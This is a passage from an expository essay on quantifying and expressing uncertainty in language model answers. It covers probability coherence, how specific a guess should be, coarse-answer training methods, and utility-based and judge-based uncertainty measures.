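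This is an old objection to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes used the example of a book whose colour is unknown. If the options are "red" and "not red", the principle gives "red" a probability of ½. The same reasoning gives ½ to "black" and ½ to "blue", but three mutually exclusive possibilities can't each have a probability of ½.

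The paper's method avoids part of this problem by always using the coarsest list that separates the sampled answers, with a single entry for everything else. The same samples and entailments therefore always give the same number, but the list depends on which answers are sampled. If another sample in the second scenario is "Queen Victoria", with a probability of only 0.01, the list grows to six entries and George VI falls from 0.37 to about 0.35.

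Nested answers can have a much larger effect. The measure gives Cleo zero bits, because she always writes "poor visibility". If she wrote "fog" one time in a hundred and the sample included it, the list would contain "fog" and "other poor visibility". The program would divide the 0.99 probability on "poor visibility" equally between them, and her score would rise to 1 bit. That happens to match her actual doubt about the distance. But the score of her colleague who has measured the distance would also rise from zero to 1 bit if he once wrote "fog" by mistake.

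A more cautious approach would be to stop before the equal division. A belief function already gives every claim a lower and an upper probability. The lower is the total mass of the sets that guarantee the claim, and the upper is the total mass of the sets compatible with it.

| Claim | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.25 to 0.85 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.70 |
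| Some Queen Elizabeth | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 |

These ranges separate the two scenarios and don't change when somebody splits the remainder. They are also consistent with entailment, since any set that guarantees Elizabeth II also guarantees some Queen Elizabeth. The width of the range shows how much the sample left open, though the difficulty with other wordings remains.

However, ranges are harder to rank. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested alternative formulas, including one based on lower probabilities and one based on upper probabilities. Neither depends on how the remainder is divided, but both predicted errors less well than equal division. That is a good reason to use equal division in an error detector, but not to read the 0.37 as the model's credence in George VI.

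### People give more probability to longer lists

People also judge the remaining possibilities to be more probable when some of them are listed separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named three of the diagnoses covered by "none of the above" on the shorter one. The average probability of everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy was 50% with the short list and 69% with the long one, while the average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

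In a second test, each of 52 doctors estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a patient with a heart attack. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164%. When there were only two outcomes, dying in hospital or surviving the stay, medical students' averages added up to 99%.

*Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Koehler, explains this unpacking effect by treating probability judgements as judgements of descriptions. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describes the same event as "death from an accident", but it brings more cases to mind. But in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical cases had no effect on the judged probability, while listing atypical cases lowered it.

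Unpacking and entailment are separate tests, because a model's probabilities can fail to add up even when the coarser claim gets the higher probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) show how this could happen in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 and three older or smaller models for the probabilities of combinations of events, such as foggy and wet weather on a random day in England. The probabilities of "A" and of "B but not A" should add up to the probability of "A or B". People's estimates usually add up to more, and the models' estimates deviated in a similar way.

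One explanation they discuss is that each judgement starts from a coherent probability *θ* and moves towards ½:

$$\text{average judgement} = \frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}.$$

*N* is the number of cases the judge mentally samples, and *β* is the strength of the pull towards ½. With *N* = 8 and *β* = 1, underlying probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 for the two parts and 0.3 for the whole become 0.26, 0.18 and 0.34. The parts now add up to 0.44, more than the whole, but the whole still scores higher than either part. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) similarly attributes unpacking in people to random noise added to coherent probabilities. Such noise could also reverse the order of two close probabilities in a single comparison.

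### Do models give the coarser claim more?

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested whether models give lower probabilities to more specific claims and higher probabilities to more general ones. They wrote a more specific and a more general version of each of several hundred uncertain claims, then asked seven models for the probability of each original claim and each version. On average, the models gave the more specific version a lower probability than the original claim in 58% of pairs, and the more general version a higher probability than the original in 72%.

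These figures count ties as failures, so they don't show how often the models got the order backwards. GPT-4o's figures rose from 66% and 74% to 76% and 83% when the researchers averaged over the five most likely number tokens instead of using the numbers the model wrote. Such averages rarely tie, so some of the original failures were probably ties. All seven models are now old.

More recent models do better on this test. In *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, gave "A and B" a higher probability than "A" in 0% to 10% of cases. Making the probabilities of complementary claims add up to 100% was a greater problem. Across 16 models, the average probabilities of a plan's success and of its failure, asked for separately, summed to between 92% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 117% (GLM-4.7-flash). The formula above allows this pattern, but a pull towards ½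 can't explain it, because such a pull would leave the sum at 100%.

However, a good score on well-known conjunction problems may not mean much. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked a model called Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the original problem and wrong in all 500 runs of an edited version. It may have learned the answer to a famous puzzle without learning the rule behind it.

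*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports a much higher rate of violations, but its test is questionable. It compares a model's confidence on a two-step question, such as where the director of a certain film was born, with its confidence on the second step once it has the right answer to the first. The paper counts any drop in confidence as incoherent because the second question is easier. When confidence was measured by agreement among 16 samples, it dropped on 31% of questions.

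But a model can become less confident after learning something without violating the laws of probability. It might be 90% sure that the director was born in Paris because it has the wrong director in mind. When it learns who the director was, it may be only 50% sure where that person was born. So the 31% includes some reasonable changes of mind, and probably some random variation between samples.

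*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides better evidence on current models. It tests whether a model's probability for a claim matches the one implied by its answers about separate cases. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a news source is careful, a 90% chance that the source's report is true if the source is careful, and a 40% chance that it is true if the source is careless. The model's probability that the report is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

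The direct and implied probabilities differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 had larger gaps that remained when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging over wordings wouldn't remove them. Gaps were close to zero on synthetic problems that stated every number, and largest when the evidence was in words and the claim combined several smaller claims. Haiku's average gap in those cases was 0.80 in log-odds, enough to move a probability of 50% to 69%.

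In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This correlation is partly automatic, because two different probabilities for the same claim can't both be right. But a user can still use the gaps to find some unreliable answers without knowing the truth. For a date, the user could ask the model for the probability of "the 1910s" and, separately, of each year from 1910 to 1919. If the probabilities for the ten years add up to much more or less than the probability for the decade, at least one of them is wrong.

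## Choosing how specific an answer to give

Someone who isn't sure when a lighthouse opened can say "probably 1912" or "in the 1910s". The second answer has no hedge, but it is more likely to be right because it claims less. She could keep weakening her answer until it couldn't be wrong, but then nobody would learn anything from it. *Guessing as Compression* gives the example "Some country will win the World Cup", which would be a great guess if the chance of being right were all that mattered.

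### What makes a good guess

The philosopher Isaac Levi treated the choice as a gamble in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, reduce his score for an answer to

$$P - q\,\frac{m}{n},$$

where *P* is the probability that the answer is right, *n* is the number of possibilities and *m* is the number that the answer leaves open. The "boldness" *q* runs from 0 to 1. Adding a possibility to an answer improves the score only if its probability is above *q*/*n*.

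Dorst and Mandelkern's own example is Latif, who has to choose a law school. The probabilities are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange one, although at 70% it is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard" at 68%. They conclude that a guess shouldn't include one possibility while leaving out a more probable one, a rule they call Filtering. Their score is

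$$P \times J^{Q},$$

where *Q* is the share of possibilities that the answer rules out and *J*, which is at least 1, is the value placed on information. If *J* is below 1.67, the best answer is "one of the four". It then becomes "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", "Yale or Harvard" above 2.80, and "Yale" above 10.25. They count every value of *J* as rational. Levi's score never favours "Yale" alone in this case, because even at full boldness it keeps every school with a probability above 25%.

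People who receive estimates also seem to value information. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster asked people to rank estimates. In one of these studies, which they recount in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), they told people that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked which estimate was better, "140–150" or "50–300". Only the wide estimate was right, but 90% preferred the narrow one.

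That result is a problem for Dorst and Mandelkern's assumption that any true guess is better than any false one. Yaniv and Foster instead measure accuracy by taking the distance from the truth to the middle of the estimate and dividing it by the estimate's width, so a lower ratio is better. The middle of the narrow estimate is 14 away from the truth and the estimate is 10 wide, which gives a ratio of 1.4. The wide estimate's ratio is 16/250, or about 0.06. The narrow estimate is still less accurate on this measure, but being wrong doesn't make it worthless. This seems right for quantities, where a near miss is often useful, and less so for law schools. Dorst and Mandelkern deliberately leave closeness to the truth out of their theory.

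In the 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster studied the people who give estimates. They asked 44 students to answer 42 general-knowledge questions as if a friend had asked. For each question, the students chose one of several scales, such as centuries, decades or single years, and marked an interval on it. The intervals contained the correct answer 55% of the time. Apart from the scale that covered every possibility, the rate was between 37% and 56% at each level of detail, and no lower on the finest scales. So the students gave coarser answers when they knew less, but not coarse enough to be reliable.

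Another group was asked for intervals they were 95% sure of. These weren't significantly wider, and only 43% contained the truth. Psychologists usually call this overconfidence. In a blog post, Dorst and Mandelkern reply that people may choose narrow intervals because they want to be informative. That explanation fits the students who imagined talking to a friend better than it fits the group asked for 95% certainty.

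People with very little knowledge face a harder choice, because an answer vague enough to be safe may be too vague to be useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that such people often gave more detail than their confidence supported, even though they could choose any level of detail. When they were allowed to answer "don't know", they could avoid this conflict.

### A date at three levels of detail

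Suppose the person who was asked about the lighthouse is certain that it opened in the last thousand years. Her credence is 0.96 that it opened in the twentieth century, 0.80 that it opened in the 1910s and 0.40 that it opened in 1912.

Dorst and Mandelkern's formula gives odd results if every year counts as a possibility. Naming a century rules out 90% of the thousand years, a decade 99% and a single year 99.9%, so moving from the decade to the year hardly changes *Q*. To make up for halving the probability, *J* would have to be above 10³³. Levi's formula has a similar problem. If her remaining credence is spread evenly within the decade, the century and the millennium, his score is highest for the whole century even at full boldness.

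The formula works better for dates if each tenfold narrowing counts as one step:

$$\text{score} = P \times w^{k}.$$

Here *k* is 1 for a century, 2 for a decade and 3 for a year. Each step multiplies the value of a right answer by *w*, and a wrong answer is still worth nothing.

| Answer | Probability | Score, *w* = 1.1 | Score, *w* = 1.5 | Score, *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some time in the last thousand years | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
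| The twentieth century | 0.96 | **1.06** | 1.44 | 2.88 |
| The 1910s | 0.80 | 0.97 | **1.80** | 7.20 |
| 1912 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.35 | **10.80** |

The decade becomes a better answer than the century when *w* passes 1.2, and the year becomes a better answer than the decade when *w* passes 2. With a high enough weight on information, "1912" is the best answer even though it is more likely to be wrong than right.

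This is only one way to make the trade-off, and Skipper argues in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs* that Dorst and Mandelkern's version violates other plausible constraints on good guesses. The table is also limited to calendar units. If her credence falls off evenly on both sides of 1912, then 1909 is more probable than 1919, yet "the 1910s" includes 1919 but not 1909. Filtering would favour an answer such as "between 1908 and 1916". People probably say "the 1910s" because it is easier to say and remember.

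### Coarser answers from language models

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) noticed that language models often give detail they can't support. Asked when Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT answered "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958" in different samples. All three dates were wrong, but the year was right.

Standard tests would count each of these answers as wrong, and many would also reject "1958". Yona and colleagues therefore built GRANOLA QA, a test that accepts correct answers at several levels of detail. It has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 acceptable answers each. A language model wrote these answers using short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database. A response counts as accurate if it matches an acceptable answer at any level, and a separate score for informativeness falls with each coarser level.

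They also proposed a method called DRAG, which samples several answers and has a model state what they have in common, or "I don't know" if the answers share nothing meaningful. For Bils, the result should be "1958". With the new marking, DRAG raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average. The new marking made little difference to models that answered in the usual way, because they rarely gave coarse answers.

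#### Answers as sets of possible worlds

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) uses possible worlds to explain the move to less specific answers. A less specific answer is consistent with a larger set of worlds, and declining to answer is the limiting case in which the set contains every world.

Their program samples 100 answers to a question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and groups them by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds others to form larger and larger sets. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that should cover the answers in the set and exclude the rest. For example, the answer "Kyiv" to a question about a birthplace first becomes "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and the next claim widens the area to all of Ukraine.

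The researchers then use questions with known answers to decide how large a share of the samples the claim must cover. This guarantees, with high probability, that the average error rate on similar questions stays below a chosen limit, but not that any particular answer is correct. Accuracy rose as answers became less specific, and it stayed within the guaranteed range, both on the hard factual questions of SimpleQA and on 4,289 Google search queries from Natural Questions, half of which were set aside for testing.

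The method breaks the Filtering rule on purpose. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the program adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common in the samples. Jiang and colleagues found that adding answers in order of frequency produced sets that were hard to describe in one claim. "2019 or 2020" is easy to put into words, but the cities in a mixed set may have nothing in common beyond being the model's answers. So the best guess by Dorst and Mandelkern's standard may have no natural wording except a list.

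#### Training the model to choose the level

DRAG and the method of Jiang and colleagues need many samples for each answer. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use samples only for training, and the trained model then gives a coarser answer directly. They trained four open models with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters, mainly on the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 well-known people.

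For each question, they sampled 20 answers from the model and found the most specific value that at least 16 of them supported. For example, if the days differed but the years agreed, they trained the model to give the year. If enough answers were usable but fewer than 16 supported any one value, they trained it to say "I don't know". They chose these targets without considering whether the value was true. They also added a small number of other questions, for which they used the most specific correct answer that the model could distinguish from 20 wrong ones.

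The researchers scored a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. They scored right answers on a logarithmic scale: 0.18 for a century, 0.36 for a decade, 0.54 for a year and 1 for a day. The table shows the results for dates. The last column gives the original model's score when all its answers are shortened to the same level of detail, which the researchers chose afterwards to maximize the score.

| Model | Accuracy before and after training | Score before and after training | Score with best single level |
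|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14% → 56% | −0.74 → 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% → 70% | −0.24 → 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% → 70% | 0.20 → 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% → 63% | −0.03 → 0.16 | 0.30 |

Training helped every model with dates, but cutting every date down to the year would have worked better for Gemma. For places, the three smaller models' scores improved, while Gemma's fell slightly, from 0.19 to 0.17.

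The gains also depend on the penalty for mistakes. If wrong answers had scored 0 instead of −1, Qwen's score for dates would have fallen from 0.59 to 0.57, and all four models would have done worse on places. In those cases, the training helped by preventing errors, but the answers lost some correct detail.

The training used the same 80% agreement threshold for every level, even though coarser answers need a higher chance of being right under this scoring. With a penalty of 1, a year is better than no answer if it has at least a 65% chance of being right. A decade needs 74% and a century 85%, because coarser answers earn less when they are right. If agreement matched accuracy, a century with exactly 80% support would score lower on average than "I don't know".

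After training, Gemma answered too readily. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% on other kinds of question that the researchers had kept out of training, such as who wrote a book. But in a direct comparison that ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, the original model won 47% of the time and the trained one 14%. In 916 of the original model's 1,103 wins, it had declined to answer and the trained model had answered wrongly.

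The training taught the models to adjust the level of detail to their confidence. When the original model's confidence, measured by token probabilities, had been low, the trained model was more likely to give a less specific answer than before. This held for each model on all three sets of test questions. The effect ranged from small to large, with odds ratios from about 1.3 to 11.3.

### A coarse answer can hide the doubt

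The usual measures of doubt are harder to interpret when a model succeeds at this task. When ChatGPT gave three different dates for Bils's birth, the entropy of its answers was 1.58 bits. If it were trained to answer "1958" every time, the entropy would be zero, even if it knew no more about the exact day than before.

An entropy of zero is right for the year but not for the day. One remedy, as with the harbour observers, is to ask a follow-up question in fresh conversations, in this case for the full date. Another is to report the level of detail along with the entropy. Otherwise, a developer who compares models by entropy could favour the one that gives the least specific answers.

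The level of detail depends on the weight given to information as well as on doubt, so it isn't a direct measure of doubt either. With *w* at 1.5, the person who was 40% sure of 1912 said "the 1910s". Someone more cautious, with *w* at 1.1, could be 88% sure of the year and 98% sure of the decade and still say "the 1910s".

Coarse answers can also be confidently wrong. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but Gemma originally gave his birth date as January 29, 1898. After training it answered only "1898", the year given in all 20 samples.

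### What "around 1910" conveys

"Around 1910" is another way to give a less precise answer. Unlike "between 1901 and 1919", it has no sharp limits, but Égré and colleagues argue that a listener can learn more from it about the speaker's doubt.

In their model, "around 1910" means "within *y* years of 1910", and the listener doesn't know *y*. Suppose she thinks *y* is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9, and that she starts with all years equally likely. The year 1910 fits all ten values of *y*, 1915 fits five of them and 1919 fits only one. After hearing "around 1910", her probabilities for these years are 10%, 5% and 1%. After "between 1901 and 1919", every year in the range gets 5.3%. Unlike "between", "around" makes years closer to 1910 more probable.

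Égré and colleagues compare the phrases using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the listener's probabilities are from the speaker's and is zero when they match. In their example, the values run from 0 to 8. The speaker rules out only 0 and 8, and gives 64% to 4 and 16% each to 3 and 5. The vague phrase "around 4" does better than "between 1 and 7", with a divergence of 0.65 compared with 0.89. The divergence for "between 3 and 5" is infinite because that phrase excludes values the speaker thinks possible.

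The result depends on how the speaker's confidence is spread over the possible answers. If she thought every number from 1 to 7 equally likely, "between 1 and 7" would convey her view exactly, with a divergence of zero, while "around 4" would leave a divergence of 0.14. "Around 1910" therefore conveys more than an exact interval if she favours 1910 and becomes gradually less confident further away, but less if her only evidence is a document proving that the lighthouse opened between 1901 and 1919.

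The listener also learns little from "around" about how uncertain the speaker is. She has to supply the likely values of *y* herself, and if she expects historians to mean two years when the speaker means ten, she will think the speaker is much more certain than he is. A speaker may also use "around" when he has no doubt at all, like the teacher who said "around 30 students". "Between 1900 and 1920, most likely 1910" is longer but gives both the range and the most likely year.

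If a model says "around 1910" every time, the entropy of its answers is zero, because counting answers doesn't detect doubt expressed within an answer, as the word "around" does here.

### Candid and evasive answers

Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that the basic rule of conversation is to give your best guess about the question. By that rule, a coarse answer is candid if the speaker has no finer answer that she thinks worth the risk of being wrong, and evasive if she has one, knows the listener wants it and holds it back. The same words can be either, so the listener can't tell which from the answer alone.

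In one of Ellinger and Groh's examples, the trained Qwen model answered "in the People's Republic of China" when asked where Xi Jinping was born. The original model had named Fuping, in Shaanxi province, while the reference answer was Beijing. All 20 samples agreed on the country, but too few agreed on a city or region to meet the threshold. The answer tells most readers nothing new, but it probably isn't evasive, because it reflects what the model consistently produced.

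Other answers are uninformative even if nobody means to hide anything. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims at different levels of confidence. At a moderate level, it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994". At a higher level, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". This sounds informative but is almost useless to the reader, and "I don't know the date" would have been more candid.

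Yona and colleagues count an answer as trivial if someone could produce it from the form of the question alone. For example, "a music label" is a trivial answer to the question of which label represents a singer. They checked 358 of their generated answers by hand and found that all were correct but 6% were trivial. A test of accuracy alone would reward those answers. Ellinger and Groh's direct comparison had the same weakness, even though it favored the more specific of two correct answers. Generic answers such as "an author" won more often than they lost against all four models, before and after training, because they were never wrong.

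A speaker can avoid most of the ambiguity by saying where her knowledge stops. Ellinger and Groh point out that "Probably March 10, 1879" leaves it unclear whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year. Answering just "1879" doesn't show whether the speaker knows the day. A few more words, as in "1879, but I don't know the day", settle both questions.

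## Letting the purpose decide which differences count

"1879, but I don't know the day" is a complete answer for somebody drawing a timeline, but somebody planning a birthday lecture needs the day. Whether two answers count as the same may also depend on what they are for. Perhaps a way of grouping answers can only be good or bad for a particular use.

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, build a measure of uncertainty on this idea. They assume that somebody can say how useful an answer *a* would be if the correct answer were *y*. This number is the utility *u*(*a*, *y*). They also assume that the model gives the answer with the highest expected utility according to its own probabilities:

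$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,u(a, y).$$

Uncertainty is the expected loss that remains with this answer. If the loss ℓ(*a*, *y*) is the utility with its sign reversed, on any convenient scale, then

$$R(x) = \min_a \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\ell(a, y).$$

In practice, a program samples answers from the model and uses them both as candidates for *a* and as possible correct answers.

### A walker and a harbour pilot

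Suppose a model uses the WMO's terms and describes the morning as "fog" in 40% of samples, "mist" in 35% and "clear" in 25%. A walker will stay off the cliff path in fog or mist, but not in clear air. A harbour pilot is not allowed to bring in a ship when visibility is below 1 km, so he has to wait in fog but can work in mist or clear air. Let the loss be 1 if an answer leads someone to do the wrong thing and 0 otherwise.

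| Answer given | Walker's expected loss | Pilot's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| "fog" | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| "mist" | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| "clear" | 0.75 | 0.40 |

If the model answers "fog", the walker makes a mistake only if the air is clear, while the pilot makes one if it is misty or clear. The uncertainty is the lowest number in each column, 0.25 for the walker and 0.40 for the pilot. "Fog" is the model's most common answer, but it is the worst one for the pilot.

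For the walker's purpose, "fog" belongs with "mist", and for the pilot's, "mist" belongs with "clear". Neither grouping is a finer version of the other. A program that merges answers above some level of similarity therefore can't produce both groupings just by changing the level.

Some mistakes may also be worse than others. If bringing a ship in through fog is five times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, "mist" and "clear" each have an expected loss of 0.40 × 5 = 2 for the pilot. The expected loss for "fog" is still 0.60, so "fog" is now the best answer even though its probability is 0.40.

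Like any measure based only on the answers, this one can't distinguish Ana from Ben. The expected loss is 0 for the walker and 0.5 for the pilot, whether Ana or Ben is answering. It would be better to build the pilot's purpose into the question by asking whether the visibility is below 1 km. Ana would always say no, and Ben would say yes half the time.

Cleo always writes "poor visibility", so her expected loss is zero, although the pilot can't act on her answer. A utility can correct this by penalising uninformative answers even when they are true, much as the weight on information did for dates.

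### Groups as a special case

The groups in semantic entropy correspond to an all-or-nothing loss, which is 0 if two answers are in the same group and 1 otherwise. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) shows that the remaining expected loss under this all-or-nothing loss is 1 minus the probability of the largest group. If 90% of the samples mean "Paris", the remaining expected loss is 0.1.

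Entropy comes from a different task, in which the model states a probability for every group and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Its expected loss is lowest when it states its actual probabilities, and that lowest value is the entropy. So semantic entropy fits a user who wants a full forecast, but many users want a single answer.

The two measures can rank questions differently. If a model's groups have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected loss of a single answer is 0.4 and the entropy is 0.97 bits. With groups of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the expected loss is lower, at 0.3, but the entropy is higher, at 1.36 bits.

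A utility doesn't require grouping the answers, so it also avoids the problem with chains of similar answers. In the earlier chain of "fog" (0.4), "mist" (0.2) and "haze" (0.4), suppose the loss is 0 between answers that match and 1 between answers that don't. "Mist" matches both of the others, so its expected loss is 0, while "fog" and "haze" each have an expected loss of 0.4. These numbers don't depend on the order of the samples. But the zero applies only to a user who receives "mist", so the uncertainty must be calculated for the answer the model actually gives.

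Wang and Holmes add that grouping responses by entailment can be wrong for a task even when the entailment judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a model always gives the same answer but supports it with one of ten facts that each prove it, varying the fact between responses. Few of the responses then entail one another, and the semantic entropy can reach 3.3 bits. If the utility compares only the answers, the uncertainty is zero. The opposite problem arises when the task is to rewrite a text in another style, because versions with the same meaning can differ in style, which is what matters for that task.

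Other tasks need different losses. When the answer is a list, Tomov and colleagues count the items wrongly included or left out. Suppose a model is asked several times to name the hazards in a harbour, and answers "fog and ice", "ice and wind" and "fog and wind" equally often. The best answer under this loss lists all three hazards, although none of the samples did. Its expected loss is one error, compared with 1.33 for any of the sampled lists.

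They also prove a general version of the earlier point that disagreement between samples shows more than agreement does. If a question has one correct answer, the average distance between the samples and that answer is at least the remaining expected loss. When that loss is large, the samples must therefore be far from the correct answer on average.

### Testing expected loss

Calibration also depends on the purpose. Among answers with an expected loss of 0.25, users' actual loss should average 0.25. The loss can be graded, so nobody has to mark each answer as simply right or wrong.

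Wang and Holmes tested this on 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, with models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 families. The utility was GPT-4o-mini's rating of how consistent two answers were as replies to the question. They used ten samples to estimate the expected loss of a randomly sampled answer. This estimate was generally better calibrated than P(True) or a stated percentage, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models that repeat common falsehoods.

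The comparison somewhat favours expected loss, because only that measure used the ratings that the researchers then used to score the answers. The purpose was also much the same throughout, which was to answer a question correctly. A more direct test of the idea would give the same answers to users with different needs and check whether the measure predicted each user's losses.

A second experiment is closer to a practical decision. The researchers had models translate English sentences into Kurdish and Tamil, using four example translations in the prompt. They wanted to choose which sentences would benefit most from a prompt with 128 examples, which takes more compute. They used chrF, a score based on shared character sequences, as the utility. It penalises differences in wording as well as in meaning, and more examples can't remove all the variation in wording.

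To estimate how much of the expected loss was reducible, they therefore added four examples that the model had translated itself and measured how far the expected loss fell. With the two GPT models, choosing sentences by this reduction worked better than choosing at random, but choosing by total expected loss didn't always do so. A high expected loss can therefore be a poor reason to gather more information.

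### States fixed before the model answers

A professional user can often list in advance the states that matter to a decision. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Matthew Dixon uses such a list to define what he calls a semantic map, which assigns each phrase a model might produce to one of the listed states, or to a leftover category if it expresses none of them.

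In his medical example, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same state. One prompt gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and a reworded prompt gives 0.20 and 0.40, so the total for the urgent state is 0.60 both times. The program then leaves out the leftover probability, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and adjusts the result using cases where a separate source gives the states' probabilities. The final probability of "urgent" might be 0.51 instead of 0.60, because how often a model uses the phrases for a state can differ from how likely that state is.

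For the pilot, the states would be "below 1 km" and "1 km or more". "Poor visibility" covers parts of both, so it would go into the leftover category. Cleo's answers would then give no estimate, which is better than a false zero.

Dixon also shows why a large leftover category is a warning. If phrases for the listed states have 80% of the probability, a total error of 0.03 in grouping and scoring them can change the state probabilities by at most 0.075 in total. If they have only 20%, the limit rises to 0.30.

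One experiment used short market commentaries compiled from US economic data. The states were "risk-on", "mixed", "risk-off" and "unsure", and Dixon fixed the map before opening the test set. Probabilities derived from phrases matched the reference state on 88.5% of the 200 test records, compared with 81.5% for probabilities that the same model wrote as numbers. The 95% interval for the difference was 1 to 13 percentage points.

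A second experiment used simulated cases with known probabilities for three states. For each of two small OpenAI models, Dixon used 240 cases to fit the adjustment and another 100 to set a margin of error that should contain the true probabilities 90% of the time. On 100 new cases, the margin contained them 94% of the time for one model and 90% for the other. The adjustment also raised the correlation between the entropy of the models' answers and the entropy of the true probabilities from almost zero to 0.74. This is good evidence for the adjustment but little evidence about grouping, because the models chose from a fixed set of codes and had no free wording to group.

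Rewording the prompt usually made little difference. The estimates stayed within a preset margin in 94% of comparisons for one model and 100% for the other. When the evidence came before the definitions of the states, these figures fell to 71% and 81%, although the information was the same.

None of this shows that a map is right. Dixon acknowledges that two defensible maps can give different probabilities, and that repeating a measurement won't expose a wrong map, because the map assigns a given phrase to the same wrong state each time.

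### Questions with several right answers

"What is a date?" has several right answers, including a fruit, a day in the calendar and a romantic meeting. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) uses this example to show that answers can differ in meaning without any of them being wrong. A model that gives all three answers has the same semantic entropy as one that gives three different nonsensical answers in the same proportions.

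They propose measuring the probability of an adequate answer instead. A judge *J* examines each of *N* sampled answers and gives it 1 if it is adequate for the question and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is the average:

$$P(\text{adequate} \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x, y_i).$$

This needs no comparison between answers, so nobody has to decide whether two of them mean the same.

Ilia and Aziz tested the measure on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using ten samples per question. One dataset had 123 ambiguous and 123 clear questions about passages, and another consisted of the 1,070 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA's development set. In a third test, the models had to add one word to each of 100 passages, and the researchers swapped in unrelated passages to create cases where the model should fail.

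On the passage questions, both ambiguous and clear, the new measure usually had a higher AUROC than string entropy, semantic entropy and a version of P(True) that asks about adequacy. In one setting, it was about level with string entropy and semantic entropy. The new measure also did best at next-word prediction, and on AmbigQA it did best with every model except the one with 13 billion parameters. Most of the variation on AmbigQA was paraphrase, so the new measure had less to correct.

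For 50 of the passage questions, people grouped the answers by hand. Semantic entropy based on these groups still did worse than the new measure did with an automatic judge, so grouping errors can't explain the whole difference.

But the judge was a newer model, from Mistral, and on AmbigQA it assessed answers using what it had learned in training. It could therefore reject a wrong answer that an OPT model gave every time, which no measure of spread can do. Part of the improvement may come only from having a better-informed model check the answers. The judge also wasn't very accurate. It agreed with people about 76% of the time on the hand-labelled passage questions, and the researchers didn't check the AmbigQA judge directly.

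The harbour observers show why the judge's knowledge matters. If both words are adequate at 1,000 metres, so are all of Ana's answers. A judge who doesn't know the visibility will probably accept all of Ben's too, but one who knows it is 3,000 metres will reject half of them.

### Belief and preference

The walker and the pilot received different numbers from the same probabilities. A critic could object that confidence should depend on evidence, and that a number that changes with how bad a mistake would be measures preference instead of belief.

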